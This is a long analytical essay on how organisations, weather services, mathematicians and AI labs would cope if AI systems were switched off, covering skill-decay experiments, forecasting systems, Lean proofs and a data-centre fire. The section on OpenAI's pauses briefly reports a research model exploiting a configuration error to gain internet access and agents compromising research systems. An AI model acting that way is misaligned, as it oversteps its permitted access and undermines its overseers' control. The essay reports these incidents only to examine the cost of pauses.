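People who can still do a task may be less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants solved problems with a chatbot that had the answers, while others worked alone. After about ten minutes, the first group lost access to the chatbot without warning, and everyone got the same three problems. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

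| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group kept more of its weakest participants. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

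How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had done equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who wanted to finish quickly may have both copied answers and skipped problems.

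People don't forget fractions in ten minutes. Those who worked alone had just practised on a dozen problems, practice the others had partly missed. A nurse in a real shutdown would also have far stronger reasons to persist than a volunteer who loses nothing by skipping a problem. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or grows over months of use.

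In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, gave up language models for four working days and wrote 200 diary entries. They often underestimated how long a task would take without AI. Some worked overtime, while others postponed tasks or accepted lower quality. One stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Several avoided asking colleagues for help because they feared being a burden, though some who did ask got better help than they would from a chatbot.

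The diaries contain no measurements of performance, and the participants knew they would have their chatbots back within the week. Postponing work is sensible under those conditions but would fail in a shutdown of unknown length. The study attributes the difficulties to people having reorganised their work around AI, not to lost skill. But one student had no such skill to lose. She said she would not have joined if she had had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

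### Skills that people never learned

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library (a collection of ready-made code). Half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI users had met fewer errors during the tasks, so they had less practice fixing them.

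The AI users also gained little time, finishing in about 23 minutes on average compared with 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using it:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
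| Asked one or two questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The programmers who asked AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who gave it the whole task, and scored 26 points higher. The groups were very small, and people chose their own method, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask only about concepts. But if the method does explain the higher scores, a firm could preserve most of the learning without giving up AI.

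In medicine, AI may even help beginners. *Reply to Henry and East* cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues, who found that doctors who used AI early in their colonoscopy training did better examinations later. The customer-support workers in the earlier outage research also kept their faster pace when their AI assistant failed. In both jobs, people still do the task themselves and the AI shows them what they missed, whereas a programmer who lets an AI write the code is no longer doing the task.

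Junior programmers also have less contact with senior colleagues who could teach them. In interviews reported in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most participants said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, only about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 software practitioners, also found that people turned to AI before documentation or colleagues, though they still checked its answers. In a shutdown, juniors would have to go back to asking seniors for help when the seniors were busiest.

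### Code that its own author barely knows

A good programmer may still struggle to repair a program that an AI wrote. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig measured this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) with 35 students, researchers and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third task. The experimenters then planted errors in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

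Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code in about 2 minutes, 80% in the code they had produced with AI in about 2.5 minutes, and 66.9% in code they had never seen in about 4 minutes. Using AI had cut the writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15. Participants who had copied the task description into the chatbot and used most of what it returned did worst.

The study's conditions kept this disadvantage small. Each program was a single short routine, and participants searched for errors the same day. One participant had accepted generated code as soon as it passed the tests, calling any trouble "a problem for my future self". Participants also used a chatbot rather than a coding agent, which can write many files without its user reading any of them. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with an agent knew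 much less about their own code than students who used a chatbot. After a shutdown, the maintainers of a large system that agents wrote over a year may be in a position closer to that of the people reading unfamiliar code.

### Staff who have left

An organisation that loses its AI may also find that it no longer employs enough people. A rough estimate of what it can still do is

work done without AI = people still employed × share who ever learned the task × how well they still do it

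Suppose a department had 100 people before AI and now needs only 60. A quarter of the 60 joined later and never learned to work without AI, and the rest can do so at 80% of their former level. If AI were switched off, the department could do 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 36% of its old work. This estimate is too low because it assumes the newcomers could do nothing, but it separates the effects of fewer staff, untrained newcomers and weakened skills, which need different remedies.

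Refresher practice can restore faded skills from 80% to 100%, which raises the total to 45%. To get from 45% to 60%, the department has to train the newcomers from the beginning, which requires people who can teach them. To get beyond 60%, it has to bring in more people, because practice can't make 60 people do the work of 100.

Cuts on this scale are plausible. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, programmers took about 59% as long with AI as without it. If a firm cut its staff in the same proportion and kept its output steady, it could do only about 59% of its work on the day the AI stopped, even if the remaining programmers were as skilled as before. Firms may well use AI to do more work instead of employing fewer people. If the AI then stopped, their staff could still do as much as they did before adopting it, but customers would expect more.

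### Working without AI on purpose

Doctors can counter fading skill by regularly working without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to record doctors' performance with and without AI separately. In a letter printed beside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for regular sessions without AI for trainees, who may otherwise never learn to search the bowel systematically.

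Neither letter cites a trial of such practice. The Polish doctors were already switching between AI and non-AI days, much as the letters suggest, and their detection rate still fell. Either the fall had another cause or alternating was not enough to prevent it. In Japan, doctors alternated between rooms and their detection rate did not fall. To find out whether the practice works, researchers would have to take doctors who always have AI and doctors who regularly work without it, switch it off for both groups, and compare how they perform.

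Supporters often point to aviation. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. The study supports the claim that skills fade, but doesn't establish how much practice restores them or what that practice costs. Aviation is also an unusually easy case. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit, so they only have to deal with fading skills, and pilots can practise in simulators, where mistakes hurt nobody.

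The output lost to practice without AI can at least be estimated. A programmer who works without AI one day in 20, and gets 59% as much done that day, loses about 2% of the year's output. Today's tools probably save more time than the small model in the experiment did, so the loss may be larger, but it can't exceed 5% even if the programmer gets nothing done on those days.

When doctors practise without AI in a clinic, some patients are harmed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if a clinic does 1,000 examinations a year and leaves the AI off for a tenth of them, about eight patients would have an adenoma missed that the AI would have helped to find. The estimate falls to about three if it uses the Polish gap between AI and non-AI examinations. The harm per patient is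 probably small, since *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that much of the extra detection consists of tiny adenomas. Doctors could avoid the harm by practising on recorded examinations, but they would only practise spotting adenomas, not handling the camera.

### Drills that produce a number

The "fire drills" that *The enrichment paradox* recommends would both maintain people's skills and test whether they can work without AI, but only if someone measures the result.

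Ordinary work is a poor way to measure whether doctors have lost skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a clinic would need to compare about 800 examinations from before its doctors started using AI with 800 from after. The average doctor in that study did about 40 before and 35 after, too few to tell whether any one person had got worse. A test with known answers is much faster. A clinic could show each doctor the same recordings, in which experts have already identified every growth. A hospital could add known drug interactions to old patient records and count how many its doctors catch, much as Oertel and colleagues planted errors in code.

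A drill also has to make sure that people don't use AI. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, the figure was still about 25%. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. Employers who rely on trust in a drill would therefore conclude that staff can manage without AI when some of them have not tried.

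In a one-day drill, staff can postpone difficult tasks, as the diary writers did, so some drills should last long enough that those tasks can't wait. The organisers should count unfinished work as well as errors. A useful result would be, for example, that by the second day a ward wrote 70% of its discharge summaries on time and missed one medicine change in 20.

### Reserve staff

A drill may show that the remaining staff are skilled enough but too few. The organisation could then keep a list of former staff and of employees who have moved to other jobs, and pay them to practise. Keeping the full old workforce on the payroll would cancel most of the savings from AI.

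If each reservist practises for 11 of the 220 working days in a year, 20 reservists cost about one full-time salary, plus on-call pay. The department that shrank from 100 people to 60 could restore its headcount with 40 reservists, for about two salaries plus on-call pay. They would still need workspace, access to current systems and, in medicine, valid licences.

Reserve staff may be unavailable when they are most needed. A nurse who has moved to another hospital can help her old one if its AI provider fails and her new hospital doesn't use that provider, but if all frontier models stop, both hospitals will need her. Two hospitals that list the same nurse depend on the same person, just as two AI suppliers can depend on the same rented data centre. Retired staff and employees elsewhere in the same organisation are more dependable, although each year there are fewer retirees and their skills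 are more out of date.

### Which skills are worth the expense

Keeping every old skill would be wasteful. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere, and that this "skill reallocation" is not harmful in itself. For example, a doctor who no longer has to search every frame for small growths might examine more of the bowel wall. The researchers compare medical AI with calculators and autopilots, and think the change becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

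Calculators are a weak comparison for a shutdown, because no company or government can switch them all off. The autopilot fits better, since pilots must be able to take over within seconds. For most work the question is how long people would need to relearn the task, and what happens meanwhile. A skill is worth maintaining if

yearly cost of practice < yearly chance of a shutdown × days of harm avoided × harm per day

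Practice can't prevent more days of harm than the shutdown lasts, or more than people would need to relearn the skill. Suppose practice costs $50,000 a year, and being unable to do the task costs $100,000 a day. If people need 60 days to relearn the task, practice prevents up to $6 million of harm, so it pays for itself even if a shutdown that long happens only once in 120 years. If they can relearn it in two days, practice prevents only $200,000 of harm, so it pays for itself only if shutdowns happen at least once every four years.

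Detecting adenomas without AI does not score especially high on this test. Adenomas usually take years to become cancer, many patients could wait a few weeks, and the Polish doctors still found adenomas in 22% of patients after their detection rate fell. Checking a new prescription for dangerous drug combinations is more urgent, but conventional software can do much of it. The tasks that score highest are those that cannot wait, take months to learn and cannot be done with a simpler tool, such as repairing the software that runs an intensive-care unit.

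Some skills are worth having even if AI is never switched off. Someone who can find an error in a program or a diagnosis can also catch the AI's mistakes while it is running. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, AI users fell furthest behind in finding errors. Liu and colleagues similarly argue for teaching fractions and reading, because students need them to learn algebra and critical reasoning.

If a skill is slow to relearn but the work isn't urgent, an organisation may need only a few people who can still do the task well enough to teach it. They could not replace the AI on the first day, but others would learn to do the work sooner with their help. Three teachers with 15 learners each could retrain 45 people at once. If the last teacher retires before passing the skill on, the learners will have to work it out from whatever records remain.

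## Keeping research going: weather forecasting and mathematics

Forecasters who lose an AI system need another one that works the same day, because a weather forecast is useless after about two weeks. Mathematicians who lose an AI system keep everything it has proved, since proofs don't go out of date, but they may not understand those proofs well enough to build on them.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

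The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, runs two global forecasting systems side by side. The older one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into a grid. It uses the laws of physics to calculate how wind, temperature and moisture will change at each point over the next few minutes, and repeats this until the end of the forecast. The newer one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a neural network trained on past weather. It predicts the weather six hours ahead in one step, without solving the equations of physics, then starts the next step from that prediction.

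ECMWF began running AIFS as an official service in February 2025. Since July 2025 it has also run an ensemble version, which makes 51 forecasts from slightly different starting points. If they all agree about Friday's rain, a forecaster can be fairly confident.

ECMWF (2025) reports that the AI ensemble beats the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. ECMWF's technical summary, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, reports gains of up to 25% but worse results high in the atmosphere, for example for temperature at about 16 km.

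| | IFS | AIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Equations of physics | Patterns in past weather |
| Spacing of grid points in the ensemble | 9 km | 31 km |
| Energy to run an ensemble forecast | About 1,000 times as much as AIFS | About a thousandth as much as the IFS |
| Speed | Slower | More than 10 times faster |
| Main advantage | Fine detail, and the atmosphere's interaction with oceans and ice | Greater accuracy on most standard measures |

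The US weather agency NOAA reports similar savings. Jacobs writes in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the agency's AI model makes a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing its physics-based model needs. These figures exclude the computing used to train the AI.

### Why the AI model needs the physics

To predict tomorrow's weather, both systems first need to know today's. Instruments can't supply a complete picture, because they leave gaps over the oceans and because many satellites measure radiation instead of temperature or wind. So ECMWF combines about 60 million observations with a short forecast from the IFS. For a single temperature at a single place, the calculation would be

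best estimate = forecast + w × (observation − forecast), with w = F/(F + O)

Here F and O are the squares of the typical errors in the forecast and the observation. Suppose the IFS predicts 10°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer shows 12°C with a typical error of 0.5°C. Then w is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the best estimate is 11.6°C.

ECMWF does this for the whole atmosphere at once. Its method, 4D-Var, searches for a starting state from which the physics equations most closely reproduce observations made over several hours. The result is called an analysis, and both the IFS and AIFS start from it.

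AIFS also learned from analyses. Its main training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced by applying one version of the IFS to decades of old observations. ECMWF then tuned AIFS on the daily analyses from 2016 to 2023. NOAA trained its AI models in a similar way. Jacobs quotes Daryl Kleist, who helps run NOAA's modelling centre, as saying that much of the models' gain in skill comes from having analyses to learn from.

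An upgrade of the IFS in May 2026 showed how closely AIFS depends on it. The new IFS produced slightly different analyses, and some of AIFS's scores fell, most of all for temperatures near the ground in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that it helped to prepare the new version of AIFS with data from the upgraded IFS. The drops also looked smaller when ECMWF judged the forecasts against observations instead of the new analyses, so part of the apparent decline came from the change in the analyses used for scoring.

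### What survives if one system stops

If ECMWF switched off AIFS, the IFS would produce its usual forecasts a few hours later. Users would lose some accuracy and wait longer for updates. Falling back would be easy because people already use the IFS every day and its operators would not have to start it up in an emergency.

If the IFS stopped instead, AIFS would soon have no new analyses to start from. Rerunning it from the last analysis would only repeat the forecast it had already made. After five days, the most recent forecast of the next day's weather would be one made six days ahead. ECMWF could start AIFS from another agency's analysis, but AIFS would probably be less accurate for a while, since even an upgrade of the IFS caused it trouble.

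Unlike the chatbots and coding agents in earlier sections, AIFS is a small, specialised model that ECMWF runs itself, so an order to stop frontier models would presumably not affect it. A shutdown of computing or power would stop both forecasting systems.

### Whether weather services will retire the physics

Three large weather services describe AI as an addition to their physics-based models. ECMWF upgraded its physics-based IFS and its AI-based AIFS on the same day in May, and the new IFS is better at forecasting sudden, heavy local rain (ECMWF, 2026). A spokesperson for the US National Weather Service told CBS News that the AI models are not meant to replace the existing ones. The UK Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* calls the physics-based approach the foundation of global meteorology.

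In May, ECMWF retired the external AI models it had run for some time: Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. All four started their forecasts from IFS analyses, according to ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models*.

Running AIFS alongside the IFS costs ECMWF very little extra, because AIFS adds only about a thousandth to the energy ECMWF uses for forecasts. With the same figures, many organisations would question paying for the old system. Unlike most of them, ECMWF still needs the IFS for fine detail and a physics model to make the analyses. Even if it stopped the long physics-based forecasts to save money, it would have to keep the code, the computers and the specialists for as long as AIFS depends on them.

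That dependence may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype called AI-DOP that is trained directly on observations and starts its forecasts from them, without using an IFS analysis for either. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks before forecasting, and can finish within minutes of new data arriving. ECMWF already runs two versions every day, but so far they use only some of the available observations, and they have to cope with late or faulty readings, which 4D-Var handles routinely. Google's WeatherNext 3, which the Met Office is testing, also takes in live satellite data and other observations.

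If this approach succeeds, AI forecasts could continue without the IFS, which would make forecasting safer in the short run. But ECMWF would also lose a strong reason to maintain the IFS, and would have to justify more of its cost as insurance. Physics-based models would still be used for some daily forecasting. For instance, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes ECMWF's AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead as experimental.

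### Proofs that outlast the AI that found them

Mathematicians can preserve a result without keeping a second system running. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The kernel, the part of the software that does the checking, is small. It accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted.

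Checking a mathematical answer is far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them in a minute, whether they came from a professor, a chatbot or a lucky guess. Similarly, if a provider deleted the model that wrote a Lean proof, anyone who still had the proof file and a matching version of Lean could check the proof again.

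Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. In Lean's main library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so that division doesn't need a special case. A carelessly written theorem may therefore be easier to prove than its author intended. Someone has to read the statement closely, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

The 2026 proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations show why a theorem's exact statement matters. A computer can check both proofs, but a person must notice that they answer different questions. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). In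 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, which the mathematician Terence Tao discussed on his blog in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

About 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's proof in 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent working nonstop. After a shutdown, anyone could still use the theorem, but nobody could run another search of that size.

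### Why a checked proof may be hard to build on

A mathematician can use a theorem knowing only its statement, but she usually needs to know why its proof works to prove something stronger. For example, if she wants to remove one of the theorem's assumptions, she can delete it from the Lean file and see which steps no longer pass. This shows her where the proof breaks, which a printed proof would not, but it doesn't show what the broken steps were for or what might replace them. If an AI wrote thousands of lines without explaining its plan, she may have to rediscover the main idea herself.

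Human authors can cause the same trouble. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston recalled proving a series of theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He thought this was partly because only readers who already shared his background and insights could follow his write-ups. In his later work he put more effort into helping other people learn to think about the subject, which a model cannot do after it has been shut down.

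Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) did this work for an AI system in theoretical computer science. Their problem is to find the cheapest network that connects a set of points, such as cables linking towns. This network is called a minimum spanning tree. They describe a method that always finds it, without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades.

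According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified what the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had produced. Simplifying is good evidence of understanding, because people can't safely cut a step until they know what it does. If OpenAI withdrew the model, at least three people could teach the method to others.

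Explaining AI proofs still depends largely on specialists like these taking an interest. Mathematicians have a good format for such explanations in the "blueprint", a document that comes with many large Lean projects. It divides a proof into small results, explains each in ordinary mathematical language, and links it to the matching Lean code. The organisers usually write the blueprint first, so that volunteers know what to formalise, but for an AI proof someone would have to write it afterwards.

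The best time to do this is while the model is still running, because a mathematician can ask it why it introduced a strange definition or whether a simpler argument would work. Its explanations may be wrong, and Lean cannot check whether they are enlightening, but she can test them by trying to use them to prove something new, and ask again if that fails. A company that publishes a proof of a famous problem could pay for a blueprint at the same time, which would cost very little compared with 880,000 hours of agents' work.

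### Laboratories where agents do the research

AI companies have handed over more of their daily work to AI than mathematicians have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

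The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved watching over a training run, but 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the rise since March may come from staff changing which jobs they gave to agents, rather than from better models.

If the agents stopped, researchers would have more trouble carrying out studies than choosing them. People still came up with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent Astra models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report. But by October, the work agents did each day for each researcher had risen from the equivalent of 0.5 eight-hour days to 5.7, more than any laboratory could replace with overtime.

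Part of the old support system is also disappearing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with failing experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, says attendance fell this year as people asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also fell. Asking agents saves everyone time while the agents work, but after a shutdown researchers would have many more questions and fewer established places to ask them.

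### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted some of this work in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped reinforcement learning of its most capable models, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. It also stopped "internal inference of our frontier models", according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Stopping the training halted development, while stopping inference was a small shutdown because it took running models away from people inside the company.

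There is no public measure of how much research OpenAI's staff completed in those 11 days. The closest substitute is their spending on agents. The median researcher's daily agent use was worth $1,500 at list prices in September and $2,400 in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of that rise may be a rebound, since the pause covered more than a third of September. But the figure was a little over $600 in mid-August, so researchers evidently still relied heavily on agents in September.

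OpenAI, too, kept using AI during the pause. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company had teams of agents attack its research systems to find ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, engineers fixed them, and training resumed. It is unclear whether these agents ran on the paused models under special controls or on older models.

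Better data is available on an earlier set of restrictions. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down the service that training runs used to execute code, then restored it with tighter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. On 7 August it added restrictions on Astra because early tests suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities.

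In the week after 7 August, Astra-class models used 59.2% less of the computing that OpenAI tracked for reinforcement learning. Researchers quickly moved to models they were still allowed to run, and those other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

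This shows that the chips stayed busy, but not that the replacement experiments were as useful as the ones they replaced. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported significant costs and delays. In mid-August many projects were still waiting for a secure place to run, and OpenAI was moving its safety research first. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements were slowing model releases.

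Both episodes were much milder than losing all frontier models would be. In August, researchers could turn to other models, and in September they knew their own company would decide when to resume.

### How much time a shutdown costs

A simple formula gives the delay to research from a longer shutdown. Suppose research runs at speed m with AI and speed k without it, where 1 is the speed before anyone used AI. In a shutdown of T months, researchers do kT of work instead of mT. When the AI returns, they work at speed m again, so the time needed to make up the difference is

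delay = (m − k)T / m

If AI doubles the speed of research and people return to their old speed without it, a 12-month shutdown delays research by (2 − 1) × 12 / 2 = 6 months. If they work at only 0.7 of their old speed, the delay is 7.8 months.

| Speed with AI (m) | Delay from 12 months without AI, at old speed (k = 1) | Delay at 0.7 of old speed (k = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.8 months | 5.5 months |
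| 2 | 6 months | 7.8 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 9.2 months |

Lost skill adds most to the delay where AI speeds up research least. If research runs at a speed of 1.3 with AI, a fall in people's unaided speed from 1 to 0.7 nearly doubles the delay. Where AI speeds up research greatly, the delay approaches the full length of the shutdown, however well people work without it. If AI finds proofs 20 times as fast as mathematicians, a year without it delays their work by 11.4 months.

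The three values of m come from the evaluation organisation METR. In November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI caused most of this acceleration, but not necessarily all of it. If AI caused 60% of it and the rest came from other things, such as more chips and staff, Anthropic could still work at 1.4 times the earlier speed without AI, and a year's shutdown would set it back 3.6 months instead of 6.

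The OpenAI survey provides a rough check. Staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team to keep their coding agents for three months. If that trade would leave output unchanged, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them. Assuming that output is proportional to the number of people, research without agents would run at 60% of its current speed. It would lose 1.2 months of progress over three months and 4.8 months over a year. The true loss may be smaller, because a team that shrinks by 40% would probably drop its least valuable projects first. Answers to a hypothetical question are also weak evidence, especially when respondents knew they would not actually lose colleagues.

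Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a reason to expect low values of m for some time. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents doing much worse on real research than on the tests forecasters rely on, and that the gap is growing. His argument is mainly about how long a task agents can finish. It counts against predictions of very fast acceleration but is compatible with a doubling today, since agents that often fail can still save time if people notice the failures quickly.

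The speed without AI, k, is harder to estimate because it changes during the shutdown, but the formula works with an average. For example, researchers might work at 0.4 for the first three months, while they figure out what their agents were doing, and then return to their old speed of 1. Their average over a year would be 0.85, and the delay would be 6.9 months. The speed could also exceed 1, because researchers would keep the software, data and results that AI had already produced.

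If AI speeds up research more each month, the delay is longer than the formula gives. It still can't exceed the length of the shutdown unless research goes backwards, for example because people lose knowledge or data.

### When research decides how long the shutdown lasts

The formula takes the length of the shutdown as given. But in OpenAI's September pause, the company had to find and repair flaws before it could resume, so the restart date depended partly on how fast that research went. Agents did some of this work, and if a government banned every capable model, people would have to find out what was wrong without their help.

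Suppose the repairs would take researchers six months at their old speed. With k = 1 and m = 2, the shutdown lasts six months and delays other research by three months. If k is 0.7 instead, the repairs take 8.6 months and the delay is 5.6 months. In a fixed one-year shutdown, the same loss of skill added 1.8 months to the delay. Here it adds 2.6 months, nearly doubling the delay, because it prolongs the shutdown as well as slowing the work.

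If a few agents could safely help with the repairs and make them twice as fast, the shutdown would last only three months. An order could allow this under strict conditions, perhaps with older models on machines cut off from the internet. But if the fault is that models deceive the people who inspect them, a person would have to check the agents' findings before anyone could rely on them.

A laboratory could keep everyone in practice by having them work without AI one day in 20. If they worked at half their usual speed on those days, they would lose about 0.3 months of output a year. Even if this raises k from 0.7 to 1, it saves only 1.8 months in a year-long shutdown. The practice is worthwhile only if the chance of such a shutdown is more than one in six each year. It makes more sense to train a small group in the work that a restart would depend on, such as finding security flaws and testing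 whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

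## Keeping records and know-how: the Daejeon fire and the Fogbank process

People who take over work from an AI system need its records. A fire can destroy records that have no second copy, as happened at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025. Records can also survive but leave out something important, as American engineers discovered in the 2000s when they tried to make a nuclear-weapon material whose factory had closed.

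### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs many of the government's computer systems from a centre in Daejeon. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire there while workers were replacing batteries in a server room. Firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put the fire out. The fire took 647 systems offline, 436 of them public services, as The Korea Times (2025) reported. The national system for reporting infectious diseases was among those that stopped.

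The fire directly damaged only 96 systems. Staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. The government expected to take four weeks to rebuild the 96 at a centre in Daegu, but restarting the undamaged systems was also slow. The figures below come from Asia Business Daily's *96 Systems Completely Destroyed, Four Weeks Expected for Relocation and Setup*, its later reports *NIRS Fire* and *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*, and W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

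| Date | Systems working again | Top-priority systems working again |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 62 of 647 | 16 of 36 |
| 9 October | 193 of 709 | 25 of 40 |
| 15 October | 309 of 709 | 31 of 40 |
| 23 October | About 450 of 709 | No figure |

The government had graded its systems by importance, and the recovery broadly followed that order. By 15 October, 78% of grade 1 systems were running, compared with 54% of grade 2 systems and 44% of all systems. But on 9 October several hundred systems that the fire had not damaged were still off, probably because they needed shared equipment, data from other systems, or engineers who were busy elsewhere.

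Ranking services by importance is therefore not enough to set a recovery order, because a vital service can depend on a minor one. A benefits office, for example, can't reopen until its staff can log in, even if the login system ranks near the bottom of the list. Someone has to map these dependencies before an emergency.

The total in the table rises from 647 to 709 because officials had started without a complete list. The interior ministry explained that the centre kept the full list in its own management system, which the fire had also disabled. Until engineers restored it, officials relied on records that staff had kept separately. For about two weeks, they managed the recovery with 62 systems missing from the count. The number of top-priority systems also rose, from 36 to 40.

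### A file store with no second copy

The worst loss was G-Drive, an online store for officials' working files. It held 858 terabytes and had 125,000 users, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. The centre copied most systems in Daejeon every day, both to other equipment on the site and to a remote site, according to the ministry, quoted in The Daily WTF's *A Government Data Center*. G-Drive's structure did not allow outside backups.

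Officials also blamed G-Drive's size, which is a weak excuse. G-Drive held about 7 gigabytes per user, less than many people keep on their phones. A bare copy would have fitted on 43 20-terabyte hard drives, although a proper backup system costs more than the drives. The ministry had told officials to save their work on G-Drive instead of their own computers. This probably improved security, but it removed stray copies that might otherwise have survived.

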